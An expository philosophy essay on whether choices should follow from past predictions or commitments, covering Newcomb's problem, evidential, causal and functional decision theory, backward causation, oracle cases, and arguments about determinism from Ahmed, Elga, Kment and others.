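# Whether a decision theory should be followed in dilemmas whose origins lie in the past

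## Newcomb's problem and the rival theories of choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. In most decision problems, the choice comes before whatever depends on it, as when she places a bet and then the horses run. In a smaller family of problems, someone has already predicted her choice and acted on the prediction, so by the time she deliberates, she can no longer causally affect part of what she stands to gain. Philosophers disagree about what a rational agent does in this position. The disagreement is harder to resolve when she would gladly have committed herself earlier to an act that now looks like a waste of money.

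The best-known problem of this kind was invented by the physicist William Newcomb in 1960 and first published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands in front of two boxes. One is open and visibly contains $1,000. The other is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose past forecasts were 99% correct put the million in the closed box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. The predictor has since left.

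| | Closed box holds $1,000,000 | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the agent cares only about money, that each dollar is worth as much to her as the last, and that she trusts the 99% figure whichever way she chooses. If she takes one box, the closed box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. If she takes both, the closed box is 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these prizes, one-boxing comes out ahead on this calculation whenever the forecasts are right more than 50.05% of the time.

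In each column of the table, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed box: $1,001,000 against $1,000,000 if the closed box is full, and $1,000 against nothing if it is empty. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the closed box, because the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. This is an argument from dominance. One act dominates another when it does better in every state of the world that the act does not affect.

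An example in the teaching chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows why the last clause of that definition matters. A student notices that not studying is more fun if she passes and also more fun if she fails, and concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to ignore that studying changes her chance of passing. With the chapter's numbers, studying raises that chance from 20% to 90%, and its expected utility is 0.1, against −0.6 for not studying. Everyone agrees that the student has reasoned badly, but theorists disagree about whether the two-boxer makes the same mistake, because her choice is correlated with the state of the box but does not influence it.

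### One formula, two ways of filling it in

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the expected utility of an act with a gap left in it for the rival theories to fill:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

The sum runs over all the ways *w* the world might be. Here u(w) is the utility of that world to the agent, and cr(w : a) is a placeholder for some probability that connects the world with the act. Under both standard theories, the agent should choose an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative. The theories differ only in which probability replaces the placeholder.

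Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the agent's credence in *w* conditional on her doing *a*, meaning how likely she would think *w* on learning that she does *a*. The best act is then the one that would be the best news. This gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so EDT recommends taking one.

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the agent's credence that *w* would come about if she were to do *a*. Whatever the act does not cause stays fixed as she compares her options. Let *q* be her credence that the closed box is full. Her act has no influence on the contents, so *q* is the same for both options. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth more for every value of *q*, so CDT recommends taking both boxes, and the agent does not need to know how good the predictor is.

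One attraction of EDT is that it does without the notion of a cause, which Bertrand Russell, as *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* recalls, wanted to expel from philosophy. EDT relies on conditional probability, which is much better understood. Causal theorists answer that EDT needs the notion of a cause. Taking one box is a sign that the million is there but does nothing to put it there, and they hold that the point of acting is to bring about good things, whereas EDT has the agent seek good news.

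Yudkowsky and Soares defend a newer rival, functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. A competent predictor has in effect worked through her procedure already, so she considers only two scenarios. If she takes only the closed box, it is 99% likely to be full, and if she takes both boxes, it is 99% likely to be empty. She therefore takes one box, as she would under EDT. But an FDT agent ignores correlations that don't arise from prediction, such as the one between smoking and cancer in an imaginary world where a lesion causes both.

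### The case for each answer

One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took two left with a thousand. If the aim is to get as much money as possible, it seems odd to call the first group irrational. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, after a question that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper imagined someone asking the causal theorist.

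Causal theorists answer that the two-boxers who end up poor never had a chance at the million. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* offers an analogy with two buttons marked "dark" and "blonde". Anyone who presses the button matching her hair colour gets a million if she is blonde and a thousand if she is dark. Most people who press "blonde" end up rich, but it does not follow that a dark-haired person should have pressed it. Likewise, a two-boxer who finds the closed box empty has got as much as she could have, and a one-boxer who finds it full could have had $1,000 more.

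Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison between the predictor's rewards and rewards for being a certain sort of person. They argue that Newcomb's predictor ignores how the agent reaches her decision and considers only the predicted act, so she need only predictably take one box to get the million. This fairly distinguishes the problem from one that rewards hair colour, which an agent does not choose when she makes her decision. But it does not answer the causal theorist's main claim, because once the predictor has left, the agent can no longer make herself predictable as a one-boxer either. Meacham finds the standard defence of CDT, that the predictor merely rewards irrationality, weak. He says it shows that CDT is consistent but will not persuade an evidential theorist, who thinks that predictably earning a large enough reward in advance makes an act rational. The record of winnings therefore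 cannot settle the dispute alone, because each side interprets it according to a prior view about whether a benefit can count in favour of an act that does not produce it.

Another argument for two-boxing appeals to the advice of an informed friend. Suppose the agent has a friend who helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is in them, and has agreed to signal which choice would leave her better off. The friend will signal "take both" whether the closed box is empty or full. The agent can work this out without seeing the signal, or even having such a friend. An EDT agent in Newcomb's problem therefore rejects advice that she knows any well-informed and well-meaning person would give her. One-boxers have to explain why that should not trouble them, and the obvious reply is that people who would follow the friend's advice tend to find the closed box empty.

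Nozick remarked in 1969 that almost everybody finds the right answer obvious and that people split about evenly over what it is. Philosophers were still divided in autumn 2020, when the most recent large survey of the profession was held. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 39.0% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 31.2% one-boxing, while 30.8% gave some other answer. These percentages are based on 1,071 people, as another 714 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Two-boxing had much more support among specialists, with 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered favouring it and 21% favouring one-boxing. That is a small group, and people who already find causal reasoning compelling may be more likely to take up the subject, so the figure is better evidence of what specialists believe than of which answer is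 right.

### A timeline, and two ways in which the past can matter

Newcomb's problem is one arrangement of a sequence that recurs, with variations, in all the dilemmas considered here.

1. The predictor studies the agent.
2. The agent may commit herself to a choice.
3. The predictor acts on the forecast, in this case by filling the closed box or leaving it empty.
4. The agent may observe the result.
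5. The agent chooses.

The second and fourth stages are optional, and the ordinary version of the problem has neither. The order can also vary. An agent may commit herself before anyone has studied her, in which case the predictor studies an agent whom the commitment has already changed.

The *origin* of a dilemma is the earliest event that reflects how the agent would choose and helps to fix the payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, the origin is the predictor's study of the agent, which determines how the predictor later fills the box. The origin can lie much further back, as in Meacham's version, where the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born, presumably from earlier facts that indicate what she will be like. No commitment she made, however early in life, could then causally influence the contents of the box.

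When an agent chooses, a relevant fact about the past may be *causally settled*, meaning that nothing she can still do will affect it. She may also have *observed* it, so that her choice gives her no further evidence about it. These two features are easy to confuse. The ordinary Newcomb problem has only the first. The million is already either in the box or not, but she does not know which, and her choice is still excellent evidence about it.

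A variant in which both boxes are transparent has the second feature as well. Meacham takes it from Gibbard and Harper, with the proviso that nobody may play if their dispositions would make a correct prediction impossible. This excludes, for example, someone who would take only the first box if they saw it empty and both if they saw it full. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, and now EDT does too. An agent who sees the million is already certain it is there, so taking only the first box gives her no further evidence about its contents. She can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one. If she sees that the first box is empty, she can get $1,000 by taking both or nothing by taking one. The predictor knows that EDT agents reason this way and leaves the first box empty for them, so they tend to get $1,000. People who would take only the first box whatever they saw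 tend to get the million.

Oddly, an EDT agent facing the ordinary problem would rather not look inside the opaque box. Once she knew its contents she would take both boxes, and learning that she will do so is bad news about what the opaque box contains. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* includes an exercise in showing that she would pay £500 to stay ignorant.

The two features make the theories change their advice at different points. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a CDT agent who could bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor made the forecast would gladly do so, because her commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. She loses that reason once the contents are causally settled, whereas an EDT agent keeps her reason to one-box until she sees inside.

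| When the agent decides | Contents causally settled? | Contents observed? | CDT recommends | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study, by a binding commitment | No | No | One box | One box |
| At the boxes, with one closed | Yes | No | Both boxes | One box |
| At the boxes, with both transparent | Yes | Yes | Both boxes | Both boxes |

The prizes and the agent's desires are the same in every row, and only her position in the sequence changes. The rest of the discussion is about the question this raises. If a theory would have you commit to an act beforehand, or would have done so had you existed at the time, does that affect what you should do now?

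There is an easy argument that it does not. The commitment was worth making for what it would bring about or indicate, and an agent who never made it, and now sees whether the box is full or empty, can no longer get either benefit by acting as though she had. Yet many people remain just as convinced that one should take one box when the box becomes transparent. Wolfgang Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes used the reasoning that EDT prescribes. They argued from the value of committing to one box, and after some discussion many of them agreed that this argument also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes. These students seem to think that an agent should still choose as she would have committed to choose, even when her choice can no longer affect or indicate what is in the box. If they are right, CDT and EDT both give bad advice in the last row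 of the table. We would then need to say how far back the point of view that guides her choice can lie, since in Meacham's version with the early forecast, the agent could never have made the commitment that would have helped her.

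## Choices that would cause something earlier to happen

The causal theorist's case for taking both boxes depends on the agent's choice having no influence on the closed box. This is a claim about causation, though it can sound like one about time because the predictor acted yesterday and the agent chooses today. CDT's formula mentions only causes, not time. Causes ordinarily come before their effects, so in practice the agent holds the whole past fixed. But if an act could cause an earlier event, under CDT she should count that event among the act's effects, just as she does later ones.

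Suppose the predictor waits to see what the agent takes instead of forecasting it, then travels back a day in a time machine and puts the million in the closed box only if she took that box alone. When she chooses, the box is already full or empty, as before. But taking one box would now cause the predictor to have filled it, and taking both would cause the predictor to have left it empty. If the predictor makes no mistakes, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 under CDT and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so CDT recommends one-boxing. The dominance argument fails because her act now affects what is in the box, and taking both boxes would repeat the mistake of the student who decided not to study.

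She does not need to be confident about the time machine. Let *p* be her credence that a time traveller filled the box in this way, and suppose that otherwise an ordinary forecaster did. One-boxing leaves her $999,000 better off in the first case and $1,000 worse off in the second, so it has the higher expected utility under CDT whenever *p* is more than one in a thousand. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, notes that variants with backward causation already appear in Nozick's 1969 paper, and that CDT's advice to one-box in them is not new. People do dispute whether backward causation makes sense, and how we could tell that a dilemma involves it.

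### The chief who dances for a hunt that is over

Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, answers the usual objection that nobody can change the past by distinguishing changing it from bringing it about. He imagines hearing on the radio that his son's ship sank two hours ago and that there were a few survivors. He prays that his son was among them. He is asking God to have saved his son at the time, knowing that this prayer would come, rather than to make a drowned man not have drowned. People act to bring about the future even though they can't change it either, in the sense of making what will happen not happen.

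In Dummett's main example, which does not involve God, a tribe sends its young men on a lion hunt every second year to prove their courage. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and take two days to return, and observers then report to the chief on how they behaved. The chief dances throughout the six days to make the young men brave, so for the last two days he is dancing for a hunt that is already over. His evidence for this custom is that a previous chief danced for only the first four days, with disastrous results, and that on two occasions when he himself fell ill after four days, the young men turned out to have behaved badly.

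Someone might try to talk him out of the last two days as follows.

1. The young men have either been brave or not been brave.
2. If they have been brave, they have been brave whether or not he goes on dancing, so the dance is superfluous.
3. If they have not been brave, the dance will not make them have been brave, so it is fruitless.
4. Either way, he has no reason to dance.

Londoners used the same argument against taking shelter during the bombing. They reasoned that a bomb was either going to kill them or not, so taking shelter was either useless or unnecessary. Dummett assumes that everyone rejects this fatalism about the future, and asks whether the mistake in it also undermines the argument about the past.

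He locates the mistake in the second step, where the fatalist infers "if you do not take precautions, you will not be killed" from "you will not be killed". A weak sense of "if" allows this inference, but in that sense it may also be true that if you do not take precautions, you *will* be killed. Both conditionals are true if you are going to take precautions. The fatalist therefore has not shown that the precautions make no difference, since they may be why you survive. The chief can likewise say that perhaps the young men were brave because he was going to go on dancing.

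This reply shows only that we cannot prove the dance useless by pointing out that the hunt is over. The two-boxer's argument has the same two-case form as the fatalist's, but it avoids the fallacy by adding the premise that the choice has no influence on what is in the box, which is false in the time machine case.

### Learning the outcome and then doing the opposite

A better challenge to the chief is to let him learn the outcome first. Once the observers have reported that the young men were cowards, we ask him to dance. If he does, dancing evidently does not guarantee bravery. If he cannot move his limbs, it seems that the young men's bravery makes him able to dance, and he should then regard dancing as a way to find out whether they were brave. This is the bilking objection. Anyone who can find out whether the supposed effect has happened can try to break its connection with the supposed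 cause.

Dummett thinks the chief's belief could survive this test. The chief needs only a strong correlation to have a reason to dance, so a few failures would not make him irrational. In other trials, ordinary accidents might stop him from dancing, such as a neighbouring tribe's attack or a snake bite. Such accidents would need a common explanation if they happened much more often when the young men had been cowards, but they might not. He might also sometimes dance after a report of cowardice, then learn that someone had bribed the observers to lie and that the young men had been brave. If enough trials ended this way, he could go on believing that dancing goes with bravery and that he can dance whenever he chooses.

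He would, though, have to give up the belief that he can find out whether the young men were brave independently of whether he intends to dance. Dummett concludes that nobody can keep all three beliefs: that the act is correlated with the event, that the act is in one's power, and that one can know about the event independently of one's intentions. The same is true of future events, but for those we readily give up the third belief. For past events, we assume that we can always, in principle, find out what happened without first deciding what to do. Dummett knows of no argument that would force someone to keep that assumption in a particular case if they preferred to drop it. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees that bringing about the past is no more puzzling than bringing about the future, but denies that making sense of it requires restricting what the agent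 can know.

If Dummett is right, the chief must treat his own plan to dance as a reason to disbelieve eyewitnesses in order to stay consistent, although he could only have discovered the correlation by believing eyewitnesses. The bilking objection therefore gives good reason to doubt any actual claim of backward causation, even if it does not show that the idea is incoherent. It also explains why the time-machine problem is easiest to describe with the box closed. If the agent could see the million and still take both boxes, either the traveller made a mistake or the agent was wrong about what she saw.

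### Does the direction of causation depend on us?

If backward causation is coherent, we need to explain what makes one of two correlated events the cause of the other. In *Causal Perspectivalism*, Price (2005) argues that causal concepts depend on the point of view of a deliberating agent, and that this best explains why causation seems to run from earlier to later. One alternative is that causation has no direction, because we can describe a physical process equally well forwards or backwards. Price and Weslake object that this does not explain the asymmetry in our practical reasoning.

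In the later paper, Price draws out the consequences for decision theory. He proposes, roughly, that B depends causally on A if an expert deciding whether to do A would treat doing it as evidence about B. He models this proposal on a view of chance from the philosophers David Lewis and Ned Hall, according to which part of what makes something the *chance* of rain is that it should guide how confident we are that it will rain. Price thinks that causal claims should likewise guide what an agent expects if she acts.

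On Price's proposal, if taking one box is good evidence for the million from the agent's own point of view, then it causes the million to be there. CDT and EDT would then agree on one-boxing, because Newcomb's problem would involve backward causation. But Price does not treat every correlation as causal. Suppose that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. He agrees that it would be absurd to say that an agent can cause herself to lack the gene by not smoking. He says that her mistake is to treat her choice as evidence about the gene, because she already has access to her own urges and beliefs, and once she takes them into account, her choice gives her no further evidence.

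A natural objection is that Price has only changed the meaning of "cause". Price lets causal theorists keep their own meaning, but asks why causation in that sense should guide a choice when ignoring it would make them richer. He thinks they have no answer, and cites Lewis, himself a two-boxer, who called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked". Lewis's remark supports Price less than Price suggests, because Lewis thought both sides could consistently maintain their positions. The deadlock is therefore just as awkward for someone who wants to show that evidence should guide choice.

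*Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* offers a rival explanation of the direction of causation, tracing it to the thermodynamic gradient, the tendency of disorder to increase in one direction of time. It argues that interventions along such a gradient influence the future but not the past, which would make the asymmetry objective. In a commentary on the philosopher Jenann Ismael, Price argues that explaining why we cannot affect the past also requires appealing to agents' own asymmetry in time. The disagreement matters for Newcomb's problem because, if physics fixes the direction of causation, a strong correlation with the past does not amount to influence over it, however the agent sees things.

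### News from the future

A time traveller might bring the agent information about the future. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge that is at least partly about the future and is caused by the future events themselves. He calls its source "the oracle", which could be a time traveller, a crystal ball or a prophetic dream. Lewis thought such cases were much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem, but Gallow argues that they pose no new problem for causal decision theory.

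In one of Gallow's cases, you and your sister each have a present under the tree, and one contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on either present, and the oracle tells you that the one you choose will contain the toy. According to EDT, you should put the sticker on your own present if you want the toy. Gallow thinks you have no reason to, because the sticker doesn't affect what is inside. If *q* is your credence that you have the toy, and having it is worth 1 to you, both placements are worth *q*. He asks us to imagine that your sister pays $90 to put the sticker on her present while someone who can see inside both presents looks on. Whatever the onlooker sees, your sister appears to be wasting her money. In this case a later event does cause an earlier one, since the result causes the prophecy, but your choice has no influence on who gets the toy.

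Another case seems worse for CDT. You can pay $50 for a bet that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle says that it will land tails. If we use the coin's 50% chance of heads to work out what would happen if you bet, the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so CDT recommends a bet that you know you will lose. Gallow argues that the mistake is in this calculation. Betting does not affect the coin, so when you consider what would happen if you bet, you should hold fixed how the coin actually lands. The bet is then worth −$50, and CDT recommends refusing it.

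It is harder to know what to do when the choice does affect the outcome that the oracle foretells. A pauper must go into battle tomorrow. She can spend her life's savings on armour, which would raise her chance of survival from 10% to 90%. The oracle tells her that she will survive. Gallow gives the four possible outcomes these values:

| | She survives | She dies |
|---|---|---|
| Buys armour | 10 | 0 |
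| Keeps her savings | 11 | 1 |

Let *b* be her credence that she will buy the armour. If she is in fact going to buy it, the prophecy means that she gets 10. Had she kept her savings instead, she would have had only a 10% chance of survival, which is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If she is in fact going to keep her savings, she gets 11, and buying armour would have been worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Weighting these values by her credence gives:

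- Buying: 10*b* + 9(1 − *b*) = 9 + *b*
- Not buying: 2*b* + 11(1 − *b*) = 11 − 9*b*

CDT therefore tells her to buy the armour if she is more than 20% confident that she will, and to keep her savings if she is less confident. Gallow agrees that it is a defect for advice to depend on what the agent expects to do, but CDT has this defect even in cases without an oracle. In a well-known case from Gibbard and Harper, you must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted you would choose. As you become more confident that you will go to one city, CDT tells you to go to the other.

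If the pauper buys the armour, it may well be what saves her, even though she already knows that she will survive. She would be making the air-raid fatalist's mistake if she reasoned that she will survive whatever she does, so armour is a waste. The oracle might also foretell her choice, such as that she will take $1 when she could have $100. Gallow says that she should still take the $100. As she sees herself doing so, she should conclude that the prophecy was false or that she misremembered it, much as Dummett's chief comes to distrust his observers.

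Gallow's defence covers only versions of CDT that meet two requirements. First, when we ask what would happen if the agent did an act, we hold fixed everything her choice does not affect. Second, if she actually does the act, what would happen if she did it is what does happen. Lewis rejected the second requirement in his version of CDT, and Gallow does not claim that Lewis's version escapes the new problems.

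### Letting a coin make the choice

These cases suggest that a dilemma is retrocausal only if intervening on the choice would affect the earlier event. Intervening means settling the choice by something unconnected with its usual causes, such as a coin tossed after the box is closed. Price uses random choices in a similar way to distinguish a seer from a realistic predictor. If the agent facing the time traveller lets the coin decide, the traveller still sees which boxes she takes and fills the closed box accordingly. Over many trials, only the agents whom the coin assigned to one box would find the million.

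However, we have to count all the trials. Suppose a coin flip determines where you put the sticker, and we look only at the Christmases when the oracle says that the stickered present contains the toy. In those years, your present contains the toy whenever the sticker is on it, so the sticker seems to cause the toy to be there. But we selected those years using a prophecy that depends partly on where the sticker went. If we also include the years when the oracle says that the stickered present contains coal, you get the toy equally often wherever the sticker goes.

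In another version of the case, an ordinary forecaster studies the agent's character on Monday, fills the box or leaves it empty on Tuesday, and is right about 99% of deliberate choices. On Wednesday, a coin toss determines the agent's choice. Nothing the forecaster learned on Monday indicates how the coin will land, so the closed box is full equally often whether the coin assigns people one box or two, and the forecasts match the choices only about half the time. Price expects the same of any reasonably realistic predictor. A forecaster who could calculate the coin's fall from earlier conditions would do better, but the forecast would still depend on those conditions and not on the choice. A proper intervention would then have to set the choice using something those conditions did not determine. The forecaster is usually right about deliberate choices because the agent's character influences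 both the forecast and the choice. An agent who takes one box from this forecaster therefore cannot justify it by saying that her choice put the million there, as the time traveller's agent can.

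## Choices that are only correlated with a settled past

Causal theorists think that an agent facing an ordinary forecaster should ignore the correlation between her choice and what is in the closed box. Their argument has four premises:

1. The contents of the box are already settled.
2. Her choice does not cause them to be one way or the other.
3. When she compares her options, she should hold constant whatever her choice does not cause.
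4. With the contents held constant, taking both boxes leaves her $1,000 better off.

So she should take both boxes.

The fact that the contents are already settled proves little by itself. If determinism is true, the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens at every other time. Next week's events are then settled too, but nobody infers that the agent should ignore her influence on them. The argument therefore relies on the claim that her choice does not cause the contents, which is true if the predictor is an ordinary forecaster.

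The premise about holding things constant is harder to defend. Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, points out that facts outside an agent's control can jointly entail a fact within her control. She controls neither the distant past nor the laws of nature, but if the laws are deterministic, the two together logically settle what she will do. If she holds both constant, only one of her options is consistent with them, so she has nothing to compare it with. This problem is easy to overlook in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor might have made a mistake, so all four outcomes in the table seem possible. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a bet in which it cannot be overlooked.

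### Betting on the Past

In Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), an agent must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past determined her to take Bet 2. We can suppose she is certain that determinism is true and that nothing she does now affects the past.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 whether or not P is true. If *p* is her credence in P, and her choice has no influence on P, then under CDT Bet 1 is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1, and Bet 2 is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10. CDT therefore recommends Bet 1 whatever her credence in P.

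But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not determine her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she is certain to lose $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she is certain to win $1. EDT therefore recommends Bet 2. Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* discusses this kind of case and concludes that CDT is refuted.

The usual defence of two-boxing is less convincing here. A two-boxer who finds the closed box empty can say that she would have left with nothing if she had taken only that box. Similarly, someone who loses $1 on Bet 1 can say that Bet 2 would have lost her $10. But given determinism, if P is false, the past determined her to take Bet 1, so no possible course of events combines that past and the actual laws with a $10 loss. The appeal to an informed friend has a similar weakness. A friend who knew that P was true would say that Bet 1 pays more, but would also know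 that the agent was not going to take it.

EDT can recommend Bet 2 even if the agent is not completely certain of determinism. Suppose that if determinism is false, the past left both bets open, so that P is false and Bet 2 loses $10. Let *d* be her confidence in determinism, whichever bet she takes. Under EDT, Bet 2 is worth *d* − 10(1 − *d*) = 11*d* − 10, and Bet 1 is worth −$1, so Bet 2 is better only if she is more than about 82% confident in determinism. Many people are less confident than that, but this does not answer the objection to CDT, because CDT is supposed to give good advice to anyone, whatever they believe about physics.

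Schwarz is not persuaded by Ahmed's verdict. He objects in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, among other things, that if P is the proposition that the past causes the agent to take a certain bet, then P implies that she takes it. P is then partly about what she is doing now, and may not be outside her control. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment uses a more careful version, in which P is the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws, necessitates her taking Bet 2. Kment holds that the agent has no influence over any proposition purely about the past and the laws. But under determinism, the laws plus a full description of yesterday entail the laws plus a full description of tomorrow, and vice versa. Kment therefore has to say that the agent may influence the truth of the second but not of the first, even though neither could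 be true without the other.

### Two verdicts that are hard to combine

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) turns Ahmed's cases into a general proof. He describes two problems in which the agent has the same beliefs and the same two options, raising her hand and keeping it down. In both, she is more than 50% confident in D, the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception.

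In "Betting on the laws", the agent raises her hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D. She cares only about being right, so it seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

In "Newcomb on the past", H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that an agent raises her hand now. She would greatly like H to be true, which corresponds to getting the million dollars in Newcomb's problem, and she slightly prefers to keep her hand down, which corresponds to taking the extra thousand. Anyone who takes both boxes because she cannot influence the past should therefore keep her hand down.

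Elga proves that no "suppositional" theory can deliver both verdicts. Such a theory evaluates an act by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that she performs it. EDT and the standard versions of CDT all have this form but use different kinds of supposition. The letters below stand for these probabilities, whatever they are. Two entries are zero because H and D together entail that she raises her hand, while D without H entails that she does not.

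| On the supposition that she | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises her hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| Keeps it down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

Raising her hand is the better bet on the laws only if endorsing D is more likely to be right than denying it, so *a* > *d* + *f*. Keeping it down is better in the Newcomb problem, however large the big prize and however small the bonus, only if raising it does not make H more probable, so *a* + *b* ≤ *d*. The two verdicts cannot both hold, because the first requires *a* > *d* and the second requires *a* ≤ *d*.

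Elga also proves that if an agent's confidence in H and in D is the same whichever act she considers, her confidence in D cannot be more than one half. Under that assumption, *a* + *b* = *d* and *a* = *e*, and *a* is her confidence in D. Since *d* + *e* + *f* = 1, we get 2*a* + *b* + *f* = 1, so *a* cannot be more than one half. An agent who thinks D more likely than not must therefore let her confidence about either the past or the laws vary with her choice, even though she is certain that she influences neither.

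A causal theorist might reject the verdict about the laws, for instance by saying that the laws merely summarise what happens and so depend partly on what she does. She would then have to deny that she is required to bet on what she thinks is probably true. Or she might hold the laws constant and let the past vary, which means one-boxing in "Newcomb on the past". Elga notes that this might be tolerable because hardly anyone cares about the detailed state of the world in 1900. He does not choose between these and other ways out, and as a causal theorist he wishes he did not have to choose.

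The philosopher James Joyce argues that if the past and the laws leave only one option open, the agent is not really facing a choice, so she should deliberate on the assumption that they leave both open. Kment objects with a case in which an agent who is very confident that determinism is true must bet on it or against it. Betting on it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. If she considers only the case in which determinism is false, she will bet against it, risking $1,000,000 to win $1.

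### Revising the causal theory

Kment agrees that an agent must accept what she cannot affect, but denies that she should look for the act with the best effects. Suppose that she can press a button to improve the world, and that if she does not, Mary will certainly press another button with the same result. Only the first press registers. Of the agent's two options, only pressing would cause the improvement, but the improvement will come either way, so she has no reason to press. Kment thinks she should judge each act by how good the outcome is in possible situations where she does it and everything she cannot affect is as it actually is.

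Under determinism, no such situation exists for an act she does not in fact perform. Kment's solution is to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts she cannot affect. For Bet 1, this assumption implies that P is false, so the bet is worth −$1. For Bet 2, it implies that P is true, so the bet is worth $1. The resulting theory is a weighted average of the two standard ones:

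value of an act = cr(determined) × EDT value + cr(not determined) × CDT value

Here an act is "determined" if facts outside the agent's influence settle whether she does it. She calculates the act's EDT value assuming that it is determined and its CDT value assuming that it is not. She weights each value by her credence in that assumption, given that the act is compatible with those facts.

This theory recommends one-boxing to someone who is certain that the past determines her choice, and two-boxing to someone who is certain that it does not. Kment therefore has to restrict the dominance principle and accept an abrupt jump in the options' values. Suppose the agent is 99% confident in the forecast and 50% confident that the closed box is full. If she thinks the past makes one of her choices 99.99% likely without settling it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she becomes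 certain that the past settles it, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that her evidence changes just as abruptly. Learning that one-boxing is compatible with the past gives her strong evidence about the box's contents if only one choice can be compatible with it, but no evidence if both are.

The theory is also closer to EDT than it first appears. With these figures, the EDT part favours one-boxing by $979,000, while the CDT part favours two-boxing by only $1,000. If the agent thinks that a determined choice is equally likely to go either way, a credence of about one in 490 that her choice is determined is enough for the theory to recommend one-boxing. A two-boxer who adopts Kment's theory to avoid losing Ahmed's bet can therefore keep taking both boxes only if she is almost certain that her choice is not determined.

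In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) blame the trouble on the standard theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if something were the case. As McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, that theory implies that if anything were different now in a deterministic world, either something would violate the laws or the distant past would be different. Lewis's version keeps the past almost the same and allows a small "miracle" to make room for the different act. Suppose someone asks an agent whether a deterministic theory is true, and she correctly says that it is. Had she denied it, a miracle would have violated the theory, so her denial would also have been correct. Oddly, CDT combined with this account never ranks asserting the theory above denying it, however good her evidence for it.

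Williamson and Sandgren suggest two remedies. One is to allow impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws both stay as they are even though together they rule out the act. The other is to describe the decision using rigid designators, expressions that refer to the same thing in every situation under consideration. Elga thinks both remedies abandon fairly basic assumptions of the usual framework, so their appeal depends on whether someone can work out an alternative.

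Kment also examines a separate proposal by the same two philosophers for Ahmed's bet on the past. On this proposal, the agent should disregard any outcome that she is certain would require a violation of the laws. She therefore disregards the outcomes in which she wins Bet 1 or loses Bet 2, and correctly takes Bet 2. Kment objects that the proposal fails if we add a coin that was tossed yesterday out of her sight. She is 40% confident that it landed heads. Bet A pays $1 if the coin landed heads or the past determined her to take Bet B. Bet B pays $1 if the coin landed tails and the past determined her to take Bet B. If she takes A, she wins only if the coin landed heads, which is 40% likely. If she takes B, she wins if it landed tails, which is 60% likely. But the laws allow her to win or lose either bet, so she has no outcome to disregard, and the proposal still values A 40 cents above B.

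Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's proof but denies that it refutes CDT. The proof shows that no single set of beliefs supports both verdicts. Fusco argues that an agent can start both problems with the same beliefs and still act on different beliefs in each, because the agent's inclinations are evidence about what the laws predict, and the prizes affect those inclinations.

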